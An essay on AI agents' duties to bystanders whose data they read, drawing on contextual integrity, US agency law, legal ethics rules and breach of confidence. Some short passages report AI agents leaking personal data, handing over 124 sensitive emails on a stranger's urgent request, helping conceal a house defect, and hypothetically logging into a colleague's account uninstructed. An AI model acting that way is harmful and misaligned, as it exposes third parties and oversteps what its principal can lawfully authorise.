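# What AI agents owe to bystanders whose data they handle

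## Who the bystanders are and what an agent sees of them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, using tools such as email, files and a browser. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025) distinguishes agents from earlier software by their autonomy over how they reach a goal. For errands like making restaurant reservations, one of the brief's examples, an agent reads its user's messages, calendar and contacts, and much of what it finds there is about other people. These people did not choose the agent, and many of them do not know it exists. The question of what the agent and the people and companies behind it owe them is fairly new, and it draws on older questions about representatives, professional secrets and personal data.

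In a hypothetical case, Maya asks her agent to arrange a farewell lunch for eight colleagues. The agent searches her mail for dates and food preferences and finds an old message from Daniel, one of the eight, turning down drinks after work and saying he avoids alcohol because of new medication. This helps the agent choose a restaurant, but it is also a fact about Daniel's health that he told to Maya.

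Maya is the agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions the agent follows and on whose behalf it acts. She is also the user, the principal who gives the agent its task. The provider is the company that builds the agent or the model inside it, and it usually runs the agent on its own servers. If Maya's employer put the agent into service for its staff, the employer is the deployer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the deployer the "operator". If Maya subscribed herself, there may be no separate deployer. Daniel is a bystander, a person whose data the agent handles during a task but who is not its principal and has not agreed to the handling.

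Researchers have paid little attention to people in Daniel's position. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that involve someone besides their main user. In 100 of the 123 roles it records for these other people, they had direct contact, mostly as co-users of the assistant or as people who exchanged messages with the user through it. Just 8 roles were for people who appeared only as information in someone else's emails, documents or calendar.

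### Four kinds of bystander

Daniel chose to write to Maya, the user, and chose his words for her. He can expect her to read the message, remember it roughly and act on it in small ways, such as not booking a wine bar. He has no reason to expect the part about medication to reach a stranger, and he did not agree to anything about software when he pressed send. *An Assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2017) urged European lawmakers to make clear that contacting someone does not signify consent to having a company analyse the message. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026) says correspondents are "likely to have no knowledge of the use of the agent". Unlike the spam filters that people may know mail companies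 use, an agent can also write to others, such as restaurants.

Someone whom others mention has even less control. Suppose the mailbox also holds a note from Priya, who lets slip that Tom's marriage is ending. Tom does not know the note exists, so he has no expectations about Maya, though he does have some about Priya. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) uses nearly this case, the anger one feels when a good friend reveals the details of one's troubled marriage, to show that people hold firm norms about where information may go. By the time the agent reads the note, Priya has already shared the news against Tom's wishes, and he can hardly object to further sharing that he cannot see.

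A third kind of bystander appears in a record the user holds, such as a contact list or a client file. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) uses the term interdependent privacy for situations in which other people can reveal a person's data without that person's knowledge or consent. Uploading a contact list is a standard example, because it exposes everyone on the list. What people in a record can expect depends mostly on why the record exists. If Maya still has a sheet of emergency contacts from last year's team trip, and Daniel's partner is on it, the partner can expect a call if Daniel breaks a leg, but not a message from an agent asking what Daniel likes to eat.

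The agent may also fetch data that Maya never had. Looking for a gift idea, it might open the departing colleague's public profile and find photographs of a religious festival. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this active collection and use of data as one of the risks that agents add to the older privacy risks of language models, such as reproducing data. People who post publicly expect strangers to look, but they don't necessarily accept every kind of collection, which is why Nissenbaum rejects the slogan "public is public". Fellow shoppers can see what is in your trolley, yet you may still have a complaint against a data broker who compiles a year's record of what you put in it. So the owner of a public profile has a weak claim against an agent that looks once, but a stronger one against an agent that compiles a file.

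### Why Maya's consent does not settle Daniel's claim

Maya agreed to let the agent into her mailbox, which settles most complaints she might have had about it reading her mail. But her consent waives only her own claims, and the claim about the medication belongs to Daniel. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) puts it, a delegated agent's principal "cannot consent on behalf of colleagues, family members, visitors ...". This also matters in practice, because whoever grants an agent its permissions is often not the person who later needs a remedy, a mismatch that *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) identifies in its survey of how agent systems handle consequential actions.

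Some philosophers go much further. Carissa Véliz argues that one person's data contain other people's data, and concludes that "no individual has the moral authority to sell their data". Munch and Mainz (2023) state the general principle behind such views in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*. According to the privacy dependency thesis, you have a duty not to share information about yourself if the recipient could infer from it something that another person has a right to keep private. In one of their cases, Smith gives a doctor his DNA profile, and the doctor learns from it which diseases Smith's identical twin, Jones, is prone to. Jones would have preferred to keep this to himself.

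Munch and Mainz doubt the thesis in this form. If sharing your own data wrongs me, you pose an unjustified threat to me, and on standard theories of self-defence I am permitted to do you some harm to stop you. In at least some everyday cases, even mild harm seems wrong. They take this as a reason to narrow the thesis, though they acknowledge that its firmest supporters may accept that such harm is permissible.

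Daniel's case doesn't depend on the thesis, because his message is explicitly about him, and Munch and Mainz treat sharing other people's protected information as a separate case that seems "obviously morally impermissible". The dispute matters more when no message names him. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) describes how one person's disclosures can expose another through social ties, similarities and differences. Exposure by difference could happen at the lunch. If the agent writes to the whole group that one guest doesn't drink, and everyone knows that the other seven like wine, it has identified Daniel without using his name.

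### What changes when software reads the mailbox

An agent may take something from Daniel by reading his message, even though Maya has already read it.

The most obvious difference is scale. Maya would open a handful of messages to plan a lunch, but an agent can go through years of mail for the same task and find sentences she would never have looked for.

An agent can also recall details that a person would forget. Maya has probably half forgotten why Daniel skipped the drinks, but stored text does not fade, although an agent can fail to find it. Agents with long-term memory also bring up details in places where nobody mentioned them. In a proof-of-concept test in *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini sent emails on a user's behalf and leaked 71% of the tested personal attributes to outside recipients at least once, although the current conversations had not explicitly supplied them. Many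 were the user's own secrets, but they also included the names of family members.

When an agent reads a message, it also makes copies of it. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the text of Daniel's message has to be sent there, and it may stay in a log or a memory store long after the lunch. A company that Daniel has never dealt with then holds a sentence about his health. Regulators have begun to raise this issue on behalf of people other than the user. The *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, extends Meta's duty to explain its Muse agent to "the wider public".

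The last difference is that Maya isn't watching. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) takes as typical a user who hands over a task and goes back to her day while other people keep writing to the agent. She sees the result, which can look fine even when the agent has failed to protect someone's privacy. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with the OpenClaw agent on sequences of office and household tasks, which found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, 67 of them on steps where the agent had done what the user asked. Maya would get a confirmed table for eight and have no reason to check what the restaurant had learned.

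Daniel might mind a program reading his message less than a curious colleague reading it, because software doesn't gossip. How much that should reassure him depends on what information the agent passes on, and to whom.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives an exact way to state such expectations. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, rather than as secrecy. A flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social context, such as healthcare, work or friendship, and each context has its own roles and purposes. An appropriate flow doesn't reduce privacy even when the information is sensitive, as when a patient describes symptoms to a doctor.

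Checking a flow against the norms requires specifying five parameters: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about (the data subject), what type of information it is, and the constraint under which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. The data subject's consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but there are many others, such as "in confidence", "with notice" and "required by law". A description that omits any of the five parameters is ambiguous. Here are the five for two flows in Maya's case.

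| Parameter | Daniel to Maya | Agent to restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Daniel | The agent, on Maya's behalf |
| Recipient | Maya, as a colleague | Restaurant staff and their booking system |
| Data subject | Daniel | Daniel, by name or as "one guest" |
| Information type | A health fact, given as the reason for declining drinks | A drinks preference, with or without the health fact |
| Transmission principle | Something close to "in confidence" | Whatever the booking requires |

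The agent has a choice about what it sends in the right-hand column. If it gives Daniel's full name and says he is on medication, it passes a health fact from a colleague to a business without the constraint that came with it. If it asks for good non-alcoholic options for one guest, it sends something diners routinely tell restaurants. Another flow, from Maya's mailbox to the provider, occurs between the two columns, and neither Daniel nor Maya is likely to think of it.

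Nissenbaum presumes that a departure from settled norms is a violation, then tests that presumption. She asks whose interests the new flow serves or harms, how it measures up to ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether it supports the purposes of the context. She illustrates the last question with medicine, where patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors or stay away. Similarly, in an office, if Daniel comes to expect that colleagues' software will pass his explanations on, he will stop explaining.

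The theory has weaknesses, some of which Nissenbaum raises herself. It presumes in favour of existing norms, and critics can object that norms often reflect what the powerful want. For mailbox agents, hardly any norms are settled yet, though she holds that one can still map the flow of information and judge it directly. The five parameters also describe how information moves but not how it is used. If the agent tells nobody about the medication but picks a restaurant with a good list of soft drinks because of it, the agent has used a health fact without anyone new learning it. Nissenbaum has grown more sympathetic to adding use as a sixth parameter.

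Individuals can also differ in what they accept under the same norms. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 people to judge messages disclosing private matters. Each message had nine versions, which varied in detail and in how easily a reader could identify the person concerned. One participant, who imagined a friend's AI agent sharing news of the participant's own recent trauma, accepted the general versions but rejected the detailed ones. Overall, people tolerated identifying details less when an AI agent sent the message than when a human did. A follow-up analysis traced this difference to recipients and to senders sharing their own information, so it is weaker evidence about people in Daniel's position than the overall result suggests.

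### Three senses of "the agent's duty"

Someone who tells Maya that her agent has a duty not to mention the medication might mean that Daniel has a moral claim. In the analysis of rights that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, Daniel has a claim that Maya keep quiet exactly when Maya has a duty to him in particular to keep quiet. Some claims of this kind exist without any contract, and some bind several parties at once, so Daniel may have one against Maya and also against a provider he has never heard of. Philosophers can argue about whether software itself could owe anybody anything, but Daniel can have a claim against the people behind the agent either way.

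Any legal duty to a bystander falls on Maya, the deployer or the provider, because an agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued or fined. Which of them bears the duty depends on the body of law. European data protection law, for example, places it mainly on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. In some cases, Daniel can have a moral complaint against Maya but no legal one.

For an engineer, the duty is a standard of conduct that the provider or deployer builds into the system through training or standing instructions. Claude's constitution, for example, separates principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests should count. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests". A message in a mailbox is what Anthropic calls a conversational input, and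 Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. So if Daniel had added "please keep this to yourself", the request would not bind Claude as an order, but it would be good evidence that he told Maya in confidence. Daniel cannot enforce this standard, and the provider can rewrite it, but it shapes what the agent writes to the restaurant when neither Daniel nor a court is there to object.

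It can only do so if the model detects that Daniel is there. Hussain and colleagues gave eight open models short scenarios about data that concerned several people at once. Six of the models correctly identified the data as belonging to more than one person over 90% of the time, but seven of the eight scored below 74% on identifying who the other people were. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, which are well behind the models in current agents, so the scores are out of date. It is still worth testing any agent that reads mail for a gap between detecting that other people are involved and identifying them.

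## Establishing what the user can authorise: agency law

Maya's agent gets its permissions from her, so its authority depends on what she had the power to grant. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as employees and estate agents. In the United States it is mostly common law, which judges have built up case by case. Its best-known summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) reproduces the official text of many sections. A Restatement does not bind courts, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

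The Institute wrote these rules for human agents, so it helps to imagine first that Maya has a human assistant, Ines, and then ask what changes when the assistant is software.

### Principal, agent and third party

Under section 1.01, agency arises when a principal shows that she wants someone to act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees. The agent then has a fiduciary duty, so Ines must act loyally for Maya's benefit in everything connected with the job (section 8.01).

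The third party is whoever the agent deals with on the principal's behalf, such as the restaurant when Ines books the lunch. Several rules protect the third party. For example, if Maya has led the restaurant to reasonably believe that Ines can order for eight, Maya is bound by the order even if she privately told Ines to book for six (2.03).

Daniel is neither the principal nor the agent. He isn't the third party either, because Ines reads his message but doesn't deal with him unless she writes to ask what he would like to eat. Even her duty of confidentiality protects the confidential information "of the principal" (section 8.05). Daniel gets some protection from that duty, because his message is among Maya's papers and Ines may not use it for her own purposes or a friend's. But under section 8.06 Maya can consent, without anyone asking Daniel, to a use that would otherwise breach the duty.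 Ines must deal fairly with Maya and tell her the material facts, and the consent must cover a specific act or a type of act that Maya could reasonably expect.

### What Maya can authorise

Ines has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes Maya wants, based on what Maya has said and done (2.01), and she must act within that authority (8.09). Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, stresses how much interpretation this takes, since instructions are nearly always incomplete and an agent must sometimes go back and ask. A request to arrange a lunch plausibly covers a search for food preferences, but it doesn't cover reading the rest of Priya's note about Tom's marriage once it is clear the note isn't about food or dates.

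Maya's power to authorise is also limited, however clearly she words her instructions. Under section 8.09, an agent must comply with all *lawful* instructions. Suppose Daniel is away and Maya, who remembers his password, tells Ines to log in to his account and check his calendar to see when he is free. Maya has no right to open the account, so she cannot authorise Ines to do it, and if the login would break the law, Ines has no duty to obey. It would be different if Daniel had shared his calendar with Maya. Their employer might also be entitled to open the account for a proper reason, but then the authority would come from the employer.

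Under Section 3.04, a person can act through an agent only if she would have the legal capacity to act in person. Legal capacity concerns matters like age and soundness of mind, not passwords, but in both cases delegation passes on only the powers that the principal already has. The section also recognises that some acts can't be delegated. If a rule requires Maya herself to read a complaint against Daniel before deciding on it, having Ines read it for her doesn't satisfy the requirement.

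Limiting Ines to lawful acts gives Daniel little protection. In the United States, Maya probably breaks no law by telling the whole table why he isn't drinking, so she could probably have Ines tell them.

### Who answers when the agent does wrong

A tort is a wrong for which the injured person can sue. Under section 7.01, an agent who commits a tort is liable for it even if the principal authorised the act. If Ines logs in to Daniel's account and he can sue her for it, Maya's instruction is not a defence.

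Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, read the duty of obedience as requiring an agent to follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones. The text of 8.09 limits the duty to obey but doesn't add a duty to refuse. Much of the pressure on a human agent to refuse comes from 7.01. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same work, illustrates this with a house sale in which the principal wants to hide a crack from the buyers. A human agent would worry about her licence, her insurance and a lawsuit from the buyers, while an AI model without guardrails would draft the disclosure form and leave the crack out. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want developers to make up for this missing restraint by designing agents to obey human laws.

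Section 7.02 is less helpful to bystanders. Suppose Maya says "don't mention anyone's health" and Ines tells the restaurant about Daniel's medication anyway. Ines has breached a duty to Maya, but Daniel has a claim only if she also breached a duty she owed to him. American tort law offers him little help. Its tort of publicising private facts generally requires disclosure to the public at large, and one email to a restaurant would usually not qualify. Similarly, a privacy rule in an AI agent's standing instructions may protect Daniel very well in practice, but a breach of that rule does not by itself give him a claim.

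Maya may be liable too. If she authorised the act, she is liable for it if it would have been a tort had she done it herself (7.04). If Ines is her employee, Maya is also liable for torts she never authorised, provided Ines committed them within the scope of her employment (7.07). That scope would include telling the restaurant too much to get the order right, but probably not reading Daniel's messages out of personal curiosity, because that serves no purpose of Maya's.

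For software, *Acting with AI* (2026) borrows from the rules on independent contractors and makes the user's liability depend on whether she controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent used. In one of its cases, an agent arranges access to events at Davos. On this view, a general request for speaking slots or meetings should not authorise a five-figure financial commitment. If the developer, tool provider or deployer let the agent negotiate without spending caps or confirmation steps, they may be liable. The main evidence would be the log of what the user typed and what the agent did. By the same reasoning, Maya did not approve the disclosure of Daniel's medication if she only asked for a lunch, but she did approve it if she saw the draft email and pressed send.

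### Does Maya "know" what the agent has read?

Under the rule of imputed knowledge, the law treats what an agent knows as known to its principal. The American Law Institute reports that the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the Restatement's version of this rule (5.03) in a case about roofing shingles. Roofers had opened packages of shingles with the manufacturer's purchase terms printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms because their roofers had notice of them.

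The rule covers only facts material to the agent's duties, and it matters only for the principal's legal relations with others. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) describes these others as the third parties with whom the agent deals on the principal's behalf.

Suppose Maya's mailbox holds an unopened message in which Daniel mentions a severe nut allergy. Ines reads it, writes to Daniel to confirm the date, and orders satay for the table. If Daniel falls ill and sues Maya for carelessness, she may not be able to defend herself by saying she never saw the message, because the allergy was plainly material to ordering lunch. Imputation here helps Daniel, whose data the agent read. Tom's marriage is not material to the lunch, so Maya would not count as knowing about it. Daniel's medication, which is why he doesn't drink, is a harder case. The fact that he doesn't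 drink is material to the choice of restaurant, but the reason is much less so.

Imputation treats Maya as knowing a fact only for legal purposes, whether or not Ines tells her. A separate rule governs what Ines should tell her. An agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want or that matter to the task (8.11), unless this would violate a superior duty to another person. Imputation has a similar exception for facts that the agent owes someone else a duty not to disclose to the principal. If Ines also works in human resources and learned there, in confidence, that Daniel is ill, Maya does not count as knowing it. This is one of the few places where agency law lets a duty to someone like Daniel limit what the principal gets from her agent. A designer can build the same limit into software. If a company runs one AI agent for both its personnel files and its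 staff's errands, the agent should not be able to access those files when planning a lunch.

*Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) examines another exception, for knowledge that an agent acquires while acting entirely adversely to the principal. If Ines copies Maya's contacts to sell them to a competitor, Maya does not count as knowing what Ines learned in doing so. The case of an AI agent hijacked by a malicious email looks similar.

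It is less clear what it means for software to know something. Kolt describes how to uncover what an AI agent "knows" as an open scientific question. For a mailbox agent, a record of the messages it opened would be a workable substitute. The larger uncertainty arises because 5.03 also covers facts an agent "has reason to know". A court that extended the rule to software might treat Maya as knowing everything material in ten years of searchable mail, which would give her a selfish reason to want an agent that looks at less.

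### Is software an agent in law?

According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt notes that the comment is qualified by the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, although other scholars had already argued the opposite. Those who would apply agency law to software note that the law already allows for agents who use discretion and sometimes disobey. Their opponents reply that the relationship between a person and a program would be unrecognisable as agency. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also cites, adds that agency law would fail in the hard cases, where software acts beyond anyone's direction, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority.

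*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of this literature, describes one proposal to amend agency law to recognise programs as agents. It also criticises the debate for relying on common law and leaving out civil law and other legal traditions, so the arguments don't automatically apply to a user in, say, France.

If the comment is right, nobody fills Ines's role in the triangle. Maya is acting herself, using a tool, and Daniel has to show that she, the deployer or the provider was at fault. That is difficult when the wrong requires intent, as the American tort of intruding on someone's private affairs does. If Maya orders the login to Daniel's account, she intends the intrusion. But if the agent can't see Daniel's calendar, finds his password in an old email and logs in without being told to, no person intended the intrusion.

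Much of the law makes liability depend on a state of mind. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so anyone who uses a program instead of a person might escape liability. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and should hold the people behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. As a general rule, they say, nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". The law usually asks what a defendant actually intended in order to protect human liberty, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence honest speakers, and they argue that software has no such liberty to protect.

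This is the most useful of the proposals for bystanders, because it doesn't require the injured person to have dealt with anyone. In one example, a user asks a language model to list another person's crimes, and the model invents them. The proposal treats the model like a defectively designed product, whose designers are liable if they were careless in designing or training it. The user must also take reasonable care before spreading the result. Defamation, however, is already a wrong. An objective standard determines how careful Maya and the provider must be once Daniel has a legal interest at stake, but it doesn't create that interest.

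Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, rely less on a general presumption. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and formed their own strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a particular legal doctrine should treat AI conduct as intentional. Like Ayres and Balkin, they leave responsibility with people and see no need to make AI systems legal persons.

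Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic about using agency law at all. They argue first that nobody can say who the principal is, because the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built the application and the user all steer the agent's behaviour. They also argue that AI agents cannot meet the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They support the point about loyalty with a case in which AI agents handed over 124 emails containing social security numbers, bank details and medical records because someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. Finally, they argue that the threat of liability does not deter an agent that has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

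Their position shifted between the two versions. According to the earlier one, *Agents Aren't Agents*, software cannot even be a subagent (a helper whom an agent appoints), so in any agency relationship the provider must be the agent and take full responsibility. The later version would spread responsibility among the companies in the supply chain. The earlier version also describes a category of cases with no agency relationship, such as a coding tool updating your blog under your own name. An agent that writes to a restaurant from Maya's own address fits this category rather well.

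Ayres and Balkin treat the people who use AI as principals, whereas Cheong and colleagues find it hard to identify the principal. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Ayres and Balkin also give each company in the chain a duty that depends on its role, so their scheme can work without a single principal.

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and doesn't ask whether courts should apply it directly. He concludes that loyalty to the user alone is the wrong goal, because an agent that serves only one person can harm everyone else. That conclusion favours Daniel, but Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and by how much. His examples, unfair pricing and environmental damage, involve harm to the public more than to one identifiable person.

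Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also decline to apply agency law directly. They use it to specify which harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the same two researchers complain that Kolt offers no concrete way to implement his ideals. They also expect software to be easier to monitor than people, whereas Kolt worries about its speed and scale. One of their main tools is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that one program can make of another. If the calendar server gives Maya's agent only the hours when Daniel is busy, the agent cannot read his appointments through it, whatever Maya tells it to do. This protects Daniel better than the threat of a lawsuit. Restricting access works less well in Maya's own mailbox, because she is entitled to open Daniel's message and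 the harm comes from what happens to it afterwards.

This dispute makes little difference to what Maya can authorise, because nobody in it argues that she can do more through software than she could through Ines. It does greatly affect who pays when something goes wrong.

### People whom the agent only observes

*Agents Aren't Agents* points out that protecting third parties is a major and often overlooked aim of agency law. But the third parties it describes have either lost something an agent promised them or been injured by the agent's conduct. Many of the protective rules depend on what the third party believed about the agent's authority, as with the restaurant that took an order for eight. Daniel didn't know the agent existed, so he had no beliefs about its authority.

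Suppose the agent reads Daniel's message, sends a copy to the provider's servers and tells nobody else. Daniel has relied on nothing and lost no money. He may still object to the copy, but agency law gives him almost no help, and it would give him little more if the reader were Ines. This gap in the law mattered less with human assistants, because they read less and forgot more of what they read.

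Contracts don't fill this gap either. Maya has terms of service with her provider, and the restaurant may have its own with the company behind its booking agent, but Daniel is a party to neither. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that unless a contract specifically provides for harm to such a stranger, any remedy comes from the common law, "if at all". The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, has left open how contracts between the parties interact with negligence and agency law when several AI agents are involved.

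Current products don't make up for this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found clear effects on third parties in 30 of the artefacts it surveyed, but these people rarely got notice or any way to challenge what the agent had done. If Daniel has a claim merely because software read his message, it must come from outside agency law, such as from data protection law or the duties that some professions accept towards people who are not their clients.

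### A check on the user's authority

Agency law still gives designers a usable test for each step an AI agent might take. Designers can ask whether the user could lawfully do it in person, and whether having a machine do it changes the answer.

| Step | Could Maya lawfully do it in person? | Does using the agent change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Search her own mail for food preferences | Yes | Possibly: the agent may read far more than she would, and the text goes to the provider |
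| Read a calendar that Daniel shared with her | Yes | Only if the terms of sharing or company rules exclude software |
| Log in to Daniel's account with his password | No, unless someone entitled to do so has allowed it | No |
| Confirm that she has personally read a complaint against Daniel | Yes, once she has read it | Yes: the agent's reading does not count as hers |

If Maya may not do something herself, her instruction cannot make it acceptable for the agent to do it. If she may, she has the power to authorise the step, but Daniel may still have good reason to object to it.

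Using a machine can change the answer for several reasons. Maya may have to perform the act personally, or whoever granted her access may have granted it to her alone. The agent may also send the data to another company, which Maya would not do by reading her mail at her desk. A designer should therefore apply the test to everything the software does, including any copies it makes. For a harmless-sounding instruction such as "Check Daniel's preferences", this means listing the messages the software opens and the servers they pass through.

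Often the agent can't verify that the other person agreed. Maya may say that Daniel gave her his password for this purpose, and the agent has only her word for it. Her word is probably enough for a minor detail such as a food preference, but for account access, Daniel should share the calendar through its own settings, which takes him a minute and shows that he agreed. If he hasn't shared it, the agent should stay out of his account and tell Maya that it is doing so, just as a human agent who declines an instruction has to inform her principal.

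## Borrowing from professionals: duties to people who are not clients

Lawyers, doctors and trustees have fiduciary duties, just as an agent does under the Restatement. They generally owe loyalty only to their client, patient or beneficiary. A lawyer who negotiates a lease for Maya has no duty to get the landlord a good rent. But professionals also have some duties to outsiders. A few require action, such as a therapist's duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens, which California's Supreme Court recognised in *Tarasoff*. Most only restrict what the professional may do for the client.

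Lawyers are probably the closest human parallel to a mailbox agent, since they also read a lot of mail that other people wrote.

### The lawyer who reads other people's mail

Many American states base their ethics rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which cover people who are not clients in *Rule 4.4*. Part (a) forbids lawyers to use means whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden such people, or to gather evidence in ways that violate their legal rights. According to the official comment, printed in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Third Persons*, lawyers must put their clients' interests ahead of other people's but may not disregard other people's rights.

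This is a minimal standard. If Maya has fallen out with Daniel and wants her agent to collect every awkward thing he ever wrote to her so that she can read it out at the lunch, her only purpose is to embarrass him. A lawyer in the agent's place would have to decline. But the purpose of telling the restaurant about his medication is to get the order right, so it would pass the embarrassment test however much Daniel minded.

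Under part (b), a lawyer who receives a document relating to a client's case, and who knows or should know that it was sent by accident, must promptly notify the sender. Notice lets the sender take protective measures, according to the comment, which leaves to other law whether the lawyer must also return or delete the document. Some states require more. Arizona's version, *Ethical Rule 4.4 Respect for Rights of Others*, also requires the lawyer to preserve the status quo for a reasonable time. New Jersey's 2004 version required the lawyer to stop reading, notify the sender and return the document.

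The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 11-460* (2011) describes a case that part (b) does not cover. An employee sues her employer, which copies the contents of her work computer and gives them to its outside lawyer. The lawyer finds emails between the employee and her own lawyer, marked as confidential. The Association's ethics committee concluded that Rule 4.4(b) does not require the employer's lawyer to tell the other side about the emails, because nobody sent them by accident. A document is "inadvertently sent" when someone misaddresses it or attaches it by mistake, but not when a third person retrieves it from where it is stored.

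Besides the wording, there is a practical reason to treat the two cases differently. A misaddressed email is a mistake, and the sender can often limit the damage if somebody tells her in time. When an employer copies a laptop, whether it was entitled to what it found depends on facts that a court has to sort out. In *Stengart v Loving Care Agency*, New Jersey's highest court held that an employee who had written to her lawyer through a personal account on a company laptop could reasonably expect privacy. It also held that the employer's lawyer had broken the state's rule by failing to notify her side. Other courts, on different facts, found that such emails had no protection.

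Still, the result is uncomfortable, because the careless typist gets a warning while the employee who addressed her mail correctly may get none, though she is less likely to know that anyone has read it. The ABA Journal's *Is a Client Sending You Email on a Work Computer?* reports that, under a companion opinion, the employee's own lawyer may have to warn her about using a work device. Bystanders like Daniel usually have no adviser to warn them about Maya's software.

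The employer's lawyer can't tell the employee out of decency, either, because the fact that the employer has the emails is itself confidential client information. If the law on notification is unclear, the lawyer may disclose as much as seems reasonably necessary to comply with it. If no law can reasonably be read to require notice, the client decides whether to give it, after the lawyer has explained the consequences. The committee adds that the employer will often be better off giving notice and getting a ruling before its lawyer reads any of the emails, because a court that later finds them protected may disqualify the lawyer.

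### What an agent should do with such mail

Suppose Daniel means to send a doctor's letter to the personnel department, but his mail program fills in Maya's address. Her agent should follow something like New Jersey's stricter version of the rule. It should stop reading once the mistake is clear, keep the letter out of its summaries and memory, tell Maya, and draft a short note to Daniel for her to send. Stopping early is easy for software, and reading on creates more copies of the letter. It is less clear whether the agent should write to Daniel without asking Maya. A lawyer must notify the sender even if the client would rather stay quiet, but Maya is not a lawyer and no professional rule covers her mailbox. A company that deploys agents for its staff could settle this in advance by making such notices automatic.

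An agent that sorts a laptop's contents for a lawsuit should instead set the marked emails aside unread and tell the responsible lawyer how many there are and who exchanged them. If it wrote to the employee's lawyer on its own initiative, it would disclose the deployer's confidential business, possibly without any legal reason. Software can set emails aside unread better than people can, because it can sort them by address without opening them. If the agent has already summarised some of them, it should tell the responsible lawyer that too, since deleting a summary doesn't undo someone having read it.

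The North Carolina State Bar also sees no duty to notify in this situation, but it is more cautious about reading the emails. As quoted in JD Supra's *Ethics And Email, From The NC State Bar*, a lawyer "should err on the side of recognizing the privilege" when facts and case law are inconclusive. Privilege is the rule that keeps communications between lawyer and client out of evidence. Erring on the side of privilege would be a sensible default for an agent too.

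Daniel's old message about his medication fits neither of these cases, because he sent it to Maya on purpose and it is in a mailbox she is entitled to search. Opinion 11-460 also declined to apply the rule that lawyers must safeguard other people's property, because the outsider's interest in copied emails is in keeping them confidential, not in owning the copies. Daniel's interest is also in confidentiality, and English law has a doctrine that protects it directly, whoever holds the information.

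### Breach of confidence

The standard statement of the doctrine comes from a dispute about a moped. Mr Coco had designed an engine and spent months discussing it with a company that was going to make it. The company broke off the talks and brought out its own moped, with an engine that he said used his ideas. They had never signed a contract. The judge, Megarry (1969), in *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd*, set out what a claimant normally has to show when there isn't one:

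1. The information has "the necessary quality of confidence", so it is not already common knowledge.
2. The claimant passed it on in circumstances that created an obligation of confidence.
3. The recipient made unauthorised use of it, to the detriment of the person who passed it on.

Megarry proposed an objective test of the circumstances, under which the obligation arises if any reasonable person in the recipient's position would have realised that the information was given in confidence. He doubted that courts would protect "trivial tittle-tattle", and he left open whether a claimant must always show detriment.

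Daniel could make a fair case against Maya on these terms if she told the whole office about his medication. Hardly anyone knows about it, it is more serious than gossip, and most colleagues would understand that an explanation offered in a private message should not be passed around. The case would be weaker if she told only the restaurant, where nobody knows him and it is hard to point to any harm. A complaint that the agent told the restaurant one guest doesn't drink would be weaker still, because his colleagues can see that for themselves.

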